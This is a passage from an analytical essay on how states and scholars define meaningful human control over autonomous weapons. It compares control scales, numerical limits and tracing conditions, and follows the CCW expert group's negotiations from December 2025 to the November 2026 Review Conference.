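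*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) offers another defence, proposing to replace "control" with "command" because commanders already delegate to subordinate commanders who act on their own initiative. A colonel who sends a platoon into a village doesn't approve every shot, and nobody concludes that the platoon is out of control. The comparison is useful for thinking about how people give orders, but it breaks down for weapons. The Dutch councils themselves insisted that a weapon isn't a subordinate. A lieutenant who sees a school can stop, report it or refuse an order, and can go to prison for ignoring the school.

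Amoroso and Tamburrini would replace the single Dutch formula with different rules for different weapons and places. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, they adapted a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack.
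4. A program selects and attacks, while a person supervises and can stop it.
5. A program selects and attacks with no further human involvement after planning or activation.

They would require one of the first two levels by default. States could agree on exceptions, such as the third level for planned strikes on known targets and the fourth for defending bases and vehicles. They rule out the fifth, which includes a Harpy that nobody can call off. The ICRC also objected to the wider loop in 2019, saying that such concepts "do not adequately capture the requirement for human control". The ICRC itself places the legal judgement at activation, so it disagreed with the Dutch largely over how tightly people must limit the weapon beforehand.

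The Dutch councils moved closer to their critics' position. Their 2021 report adopted the five levels and suggested that operators should be able to monitor a weapon remotely and intervene, especially where it may kill. It also suggested designing weapons to shut down if they stay out longer or go further than planned. The councils called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, which they now described as using machine learning to select and engage targets with nobody involved or able to intervene. Unlike the 2015 description of an imaginary machine, this could cover weapons that people might actually build. It might still not cover an older Harpy, which only matches radar signals.

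Amoroso and Tamburrini's criticism is the most damaging to the sufficiency claim because it applies even when the staff planned well, kept good records and named a responsible commander. If civilians or targets can move during the flight, a plan can't replace someone who sees what has changed. A crew that planned for two weeks before sending a Harpy over a town for nine hours would still need somebody who could call the weapon off. But the criticism doesn't show that every weapon needs supervision. Over a sea that holds only enemy warships, a supervisor would add little, and requiring one would make the weapon depend on a radio link that the enemy can jam.

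## What would a distributed standard need in order to bind anyone?

Roorda's version of the sufficiency claim survives these objections and is sound advice for a careful commander. As a rule between states, though, it leaves commanders to judge whether their own reasons for expecting lawful effects are good enough. A standard binds commanders only if it forbids some launches they want to make and could defend in a briefing. It is much stronger if somebody outside the headquarters can check whether they follow it.

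Several scholars still consider the whole targeting process but also propose limits. The drone that searched 100 square kilometres around a main road for eight hours is a good test of their proposals, because its staff never broke a limit they had set themselves.

### Limits with a number in them

In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, Boulanin, Davison, Goussac and colleagues (2020) describe the same three kinds of control as Puscas: over the weapon's settings, over the place where people use it, and through what they do while it operates. Controls on settings include a mechanism that makes the weapon shut itself down. Controls on place include warnings and exclusion zones that keep civilians out.

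Planners can set the weapon's parameters and choose its environment before launch, so the scheme suits the distributed view, but it also covers what people do during the flight. Forces are meant to combine these measures as the situation requires.

The scheme shows what was missing over the main road, where nobody kept civilians out of the woodland or could see them arrive. But it forbids very little until somebody decides which controls are mandatory and how strict they must be. The staff did limit the drone's targets, area and flight time, and the scheme sets no maximum that would rule out the eight hours they chose.

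A numerical limit would help a distributed standard bind states, and it needn't be the same number of hours everywhere. Suppose states agreed that a weapon nobody can recall may fly only while the chance of civilians moving unexpectedly into its search area stays below 5 percent. If civilians do so at random about once every 40 hours near a certain front line, the chance during an eight-hour flight is 1 − e^(−8/40), or about 18 percent. The longest permitted flight would be about two hours. Over a stretch of sea that a stray ferry enters once every 1,000 hours, the same rule would allow about 51 hours.

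The length of the flight depends on the situation, but the 5 percent stays fixed. The 40-hour estimate would often be rough, and badly wrong on a morning when someone attacks the town. But an investigator could check it against the reconnaissance logs, which they can't do with a word like "appropriate".

The ICRC's proposals for a treaty rely more on prohibitions. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people, because it could hardly imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not risk attacking civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also asked them to restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location, and can stop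 being lawful targets while the weapon is searching. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops and then goes back to carrying passengers.

These prohibitions are easier to check than a planning process, because an inspector could look at the target descriptions stored in the weapon. They would stop a force from sending a drone to hunt lorries that deliver fuel to an army. They wouldn't have stopped the drone over the main road, because its targets were military radars, so the standard would still need a time limit or a link to an operator.

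### Direct selection unless states agree otherwise

Amoroso and Tamburrini propose five levels of control, which forbid much more because a person must select the target or choose among a program's suggestions unless states have agreed on an exception. They want human control to prevent a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians, ensure that somebody can answer for the result, and keep decisions about life and dignity with moral agents.

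In the valley with the rocket launchers, this would rule out authorising strikes on two types of launcher until 14:00, and letting the network redirect munitions by itself. A watch officer can stop the strikes in both set-ups, but Amoroso and Tamburrini accept supervision alone only for purposes such as defending a base. A strict reading of their default would even rule out the set-up in which the officer approves each strike, at least for launchers that turn up during the day, because the program would have to offer the officer several targets to choose from.

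The proposal's strength is that a state wanting more autonomy must first persuade the others. Under most governments' formulas, critics must show that a particular use goes too far. But the levels describe who does what and give little indication of how well. On this scale, an officer who gets 20 seconds to pick one of three suggested names has more control than one who studies a single proposal for an hour. The scale also sets no limit on the age of an approval, which matters if staff approve strikes on nine launchers at dawn and the last strike comes in the afternoon. To bind a hurried headquarters, the levels would need a minimum review time and a maximum age for approvals.

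### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, 2018) draws two conditions for such control from a philosophical theory of moral responsibility. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The second, tracing, requires that its actions lead back to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible.

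Neither condition requires an operator at the moment of the strike, so a supporter of the distributed view can adopt both, but they are still demanding. The commander of the drone over the road had a strong reason not to kill ten people beside a radar, but the drone couldn't detect people, so that reason had no effect on what it did at noon. The drone fails the tracking condition however carefully the staff planned at dawn. A landmine that can't tell a soldier from a child fails it too.

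The network that struck a grain trailer fails the tracing condition because nobody who built or commanded it understood that six looks by the same software would produce false certainty. If the condition applied to a whole network, a force would have to show before the launch that somebody understood how the parts behaved together, and naming a responsible commander afterward wouldn't be enough.

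An inspector can't measure "responds to moral reasons" directly, but testers could approximate it by putting dummies next to the radar in 100 trial flights and counting how often the weapon holds fire. The invented drone would attack every time. A more capable weapon might hold fire in 97 flights, and somebody would have to decide whether three failures are too many.

The test also shows why many campaigners would find tracking insufficient. A machine that reliably noticed civilians and held its fire could pass with nobody watching, so the condition encourages better machines at least as much as human oversight. Human Rights Watch wants a person to judge each attack and would not accept a machine as a substitute.

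### Someone to answer to

In *Accountability and Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum (2021) treat accountability as an obligation to explain one's conduct to a forum, such as a superior, a court or a parliament. Their framework for oversight extends beyond the technical system to the people working with it and the institutions that govern them. Each of these three layers needs controls before, during and after deployment, which gives nine places to check for them.

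Testing is a technical control before deployment, a watch officer is a human control during it, and a parliamentary inquiry is an institutional control afterwards. Filling in this three-by-three grid for a real force would show where it has no controls. The controls around the strike on the school in Minab look weak on this grid, because the Pentagon planned to hold back its report until after the elections and had cut most of its civilian harm staff.

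Used as a legal standard, the framework would forbid a force to deploy autonomous weapons when nobody outside the chain of command could demand an explanation. That would exclude a good many armed forces, though it wouldn't forbid any particular weapon or flight. It would also provide someone to enforce the other proposals, since a 5 percent ceiling does little if no one may ask to see the estimate. Its weakness is that a government can set up all nine controls and staff them with people who always agree, much as the reviewers before the Belgrade strike all signed a target folder that identified the wrong building.

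### What 198 experts chose

UNIDIR gave practitioners a chance to say how much control they would want in particular cases. Between September 2020 and June 2021 it ran six table-top exercises with 198 technical, military and legal experts from 75 countries. As Persi Paoli, Spazian and Anand (2021) report in *Table-Top Exercises on the Human Element and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the experts discussed four invented land attacks, with targets that were fixed or mobile, in known or unknown places, and with more or less risk to civilians. For each step, from finding the target to assessing the damage, they chose among four options:

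- direct control by an operator
- a machine that needs an operator to validate its actions
- a machine that an operator supervises and can stop
- a machine that works without supervision

The experts didn't reach consensus, but few consistently chose either extreme. They were most willing to let machines find, fix and track the target. For the last checks before an attack, the lawyers leaned towards direct control when civilians were at risk, while the technical and military experts would also consider a machine that needs validation. On average, the experts wanted the strictest control over the engagement. The exception was a target in a known location with little or no risk to civilians, where their choices were spread almost evenly over the four options.

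The legal experts thought a person's power to approve or veto could be enough in some circumstances, but they assumed that operators could always communicate with the weapon. Military experts disagreed about what to do without that link. Some saw the ability to keep working as a main advantage of autonomy, while others worried that commanders would lose track of the weapon and be unable to intervene.

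These results are only a rough guide. The organisers meant the scores to start discussion, not to support statistics, and some experts complained that the scenarios left out information they would need, such as what the enemy could do. After a trial run, the organisers dropped the earlier stages of targeting to save time. The exercises therefore didn't test whether good planning can replace control at the strike, which is the most important question for the distributed view.

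Still, the experts' answers varied with two facts that a rule could use, whether people know where the target is and how likely civilians are to be nearby. Persi Paoli and colleagues also found that the right degree of autonomy at one step may depend on the degree at the steps before and after it. A standard that limited each step separately could therefore permit a combination that nobody would accept as a whole.

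### The Geneva text of December 2025

States have been writing their own standard. The GGE on LAWS had provisional consensus on a text dated 18 December 2025, called a rolling text because the chair kept revising it. Its definition uses the phrase "functionally integrated combination", which can cover a network. The definition still includes a weapon when an operator has set its target parameters, so it covers a Harpy that a crew sends after "enemy radars".

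The text prohibits using such a weapon if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. To ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control", states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements the weapon may carry out by itself. The weapon shouldn't be able to change its mission significantly on its own, for example by learning during flight. It should also have a way to be switched off in time, or to destroy or deactivate itself. A separate provision calls for judgement and control "across the lifecycle" of the weapon, alongside legal reviews and realistic testing.

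This version of the distributed view includes the SIPRI and ICRC controls. It lists reasonable things to limit but doesn't say how strict the limits must be. At the last session, the ICRC itself pointed out that the measures set no maximum area or time, while defending them against states that found them too strict. Without such maximums, the staff who launched the drone over the main road could show that they had limited all four things.

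### What changed by September 2026

The experts held their final session from 31 August to 4 September 2026 and adopted their report by consensus on the last evening. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists it as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Delegates explained their positions in open session. The transcripts in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) were made by speech recognition, and the UN doesn't treat them as official records. Small differences in wording matter here, so quotations from the transcripts are best read as approximate.

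The table tracks the main provisions from December through the 2026 drafts. It covers the drafting and the chair's statements, which are a guide to the final report but do not replace its wording.

| Provision | December 2025 | In the drafting of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an autonomous weapon | A combination that can identify, select and engage targets by itself | Still based on capability, with an exclusion for targets that people have specifically chosen |
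| Main requirement | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment", with the context moved to a separate paragraph |
| Number of engagements | On the list of things to limit | Removed from the chair's proposals in the last week; several states and the ICRC wanted it back |
| Kinds of target | Restricted to "military objects" | The ICRC reported in August that the restriction had gone |
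| Manufacture and transfer | States "shall refrain" from making or transferring weapons that can't be used lawfully | Deleted on 3 September |
| How the weapon works | Testing and training, so that people understand it | The July draft added requirements for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability; the chair kept them on 3 September, with clarifications |

The drafting also improved the text by requiring that people can trace and explain what a weapon did, which would help the investigator of the grain trailer more than anything in the December version. But most of the losses were in the parts that an outsider could check. They could tell fairly easily from a drone's log whether it attacked something other than a military object or fired more often than its limit allowed.

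The chair deleted the paragraph on manufacture and left the subject for later negotiations. According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, he did so because some delegations couldn't accept "shall", which sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have.

Norway wanted to keep the limit on the number of engagements because a weapon that needs new authorisation after, say, two strikes stays closer to what its commander intended. Over the main road, such a limit might have saved some of the people in the woodland, depending on which radars the drone found first. The chair didn't mention restoring the limit when he introduced the draft of 3 September.

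### Paragraph 25 and the people who choose the target

The definition is in paragraph 25, and the argument over it lasted until the final day. Before the report was put forward for adoption, the chair read out the understandings the group had worked from, which are in the United Nations transcript.

The definition depends on what a system "is capable of", regardless of what it was designed for or mainly does. The group considered proposals based on design purpose or main function but didn't adopt them. A government therefore can't take a weapon outside the definition by calling it defensive or by pointing out that its crews normally use it for something else.

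The chair also explained that the exclusion for a "specific group of targets" covers a group that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. Naming a category isn't enough, so a commander couldn't use the exclusion just by calling "the launchers in this valley" a group.

A definition based on capability is hard to reconcile with an exclusion based on choice. The valley network can always do everything in the definition, but the exclusion seems to apply when an officer approves a particular launcher. The chair said only that the two sentences should be read together and consistently.

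The exclusion's lack of a time limit is a more serious gap. According to the United Nations transcript of an earlier meeting, Ireland called the exclusion a loophole, because an operator's assessment of a target gets worse the longer the weapon operates and the further it goes. Brazil had proposed tying the exclusion to the time and circumstances of the attack, and several states supported that, but the understanding the chair read out has no such condition. On that reading, the definition excludes a network that spends nine hours hunting nine launchers its staff approved at dawn but covers one sent after two types of launcher for twenty minutes, even though the staff know much more about the second attack. New Zealand wanted the exclusion read narrowly, so that nobody would think such systems exempt from other safeguards.

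The ICRC and several states, including Bangladesh, preferred the stricter phrase "a group of specific targets", which would require a person to choose each member of the group. South Korea thought it made the wording redundant, and Spain also preferred the chair's version.

### Is a decision at dawn enough?

The hardest argument of the last week was over the chair's proposal that people may exercise control "directly or indirectly, provided they determine" from the anticipated effects of the attack that it will comply with the law. This wording came close to putting the sufficiency claim into the text.

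Israel wanted to go further and drop the determination. According to the United Nations transcript, it argued that people exercise judgement through design, mission planning and activation, and that the text should address lawful outcomes, not how a force decides. Canada and Britain also defended control before the strike. Britain made the scrutiny claim when it warned that focusing on a single point in the weapon's life would miss the governance that supports lawful conduct.

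Pakistan objected to the word "provided" in the sentence because, under that wording, the requirement is met once a commander has made the determination in good faith, whatever the weapon does next and whether or not anyone could restrain it. Pakistan contrasted care, a standard of conduct, with capacity, an ability to act. Norway raised the same worry in legal terms, saying that deciding before activation is sometimes enough, but that the duty of constant care requires people to reassess as circumstances change.

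Norway, building on an Irish proposal, offered an alternative that allowed indirect control and explicitly did not require constant direct control. But people would have to "retain the capacity to give effect" to their judgements, including when changed circumstances call for a new one. Singapore doubted that this was workable, because an air defence system has only seconds to act and nobody could usefully intervene. Norway replied that it didn't mean constant control, but that people must be able to apply a judgement to the weapon at the time the law requires that judgement.

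The commander who sent the drone over the main road made a reasonable determination at 06:00 and would have satisfied the chair's sentence. Under Norway's sentence, a drone without a radio link was probably the wrong weapon for that area, because people could foreseeably need to reassess the attack during an eight-hour flight. They probably wouldn't need to over a sea with only warships in it, so the same drone could be used there. Norway's wording therefore keeps most of the distributed view but still forbids something a sensible staff might want to do. It was the best candidate for a standard that could bind anyone among the sentences states discussed that week.

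The chair rewrote the paragraph and took it into informal talks on the evening of 3 September. A week later, he introduced the adopted report to the Review Conference's preparatory committee and said it contained a requirement for control and human judgement, and specified how people exercise them. That description is general enough to fit either side's wording. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript records the phrase as "controlling human judgment", presumably a software transcription error.

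States also disagreed about whether the measures that follow are obligations. The ICRC, Egypt and Pakistan opposed making them optional, while Canada and Israel regarded them as tools that a force may use where suitable. Norway praised the chair's introductory line as "quite clever" because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. That ambiguity helps diplomats finish a report, but a military lawyer couldn't tell from the line whether a launch without a time limit is allowed.

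### Türkiye's reservations

According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said on 4 September that it was joining the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations and that "must" in the text reflects duties each state already has. Türkiye isn't a party to Additional Protocol I, so it didn't accept that these passages describe customary law that binds everyone.

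It added that references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond existing law and shouldn't be read as requiring constant direct control at every phase. A weapon may also act autonomously, including to protect itself, within mission parameters that a person has authorised beforehand. Türkiye maintained that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding treaty.

Only one state made this statement, and it doesn't change the text for the others. But several governments agree with it in substance, including Israel and Russia, which also believe that existing law is sufficient. If the elements ever become a treaty, lawyers may use the drafting record to interpret unclear words. That record includes both the chair's explanation of "specific group" and Türkiye's denial that the word "control" adds anything.

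Other states accepted the text without much enthusiasm. Switzerland called the 3 September draft the minimum basis for moving forward. Austria told the preparatory committee that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute, and that another mandate only to deliberate wouldn't resolve the outstanding issues.

### Two more years

The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the elements. By August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the text, 66 of them parties to the convention. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations.

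The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November without agreeing to that. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that it decided to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The experts will continue for two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, explains that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". Most countries supported binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them.

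Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and insisted that a binding instrument was still possible, though the Secretary-General had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and, according to Anews, urged states to act on a call for negotiations that 163 of them had backed in a General Assembly committee the month before. Stop Killer Robots described the mandate as "watered-down", and Human Rights Watch complained that the agreement lacked the steps needed to adopt new rules.

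The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a text that would constrain it. This explains much of the drafting, including the measures that are neither mandatory nor optional. Even a binding protocol would apply only to the states that accept it, because each party chooses which protocols to join.

The 163 states could instead negotiate a treaty elsewhere by majority, as governments did for anti-personnel mines in the 1990s and for cluster munitions in 2008. The treaty could then set a maximum flight time, ban the targeting of people or include Norway's requirement that people stay able to act on a new judgement. The United States and Russia joined neither earlier treaty and would be unlikely to join this one.
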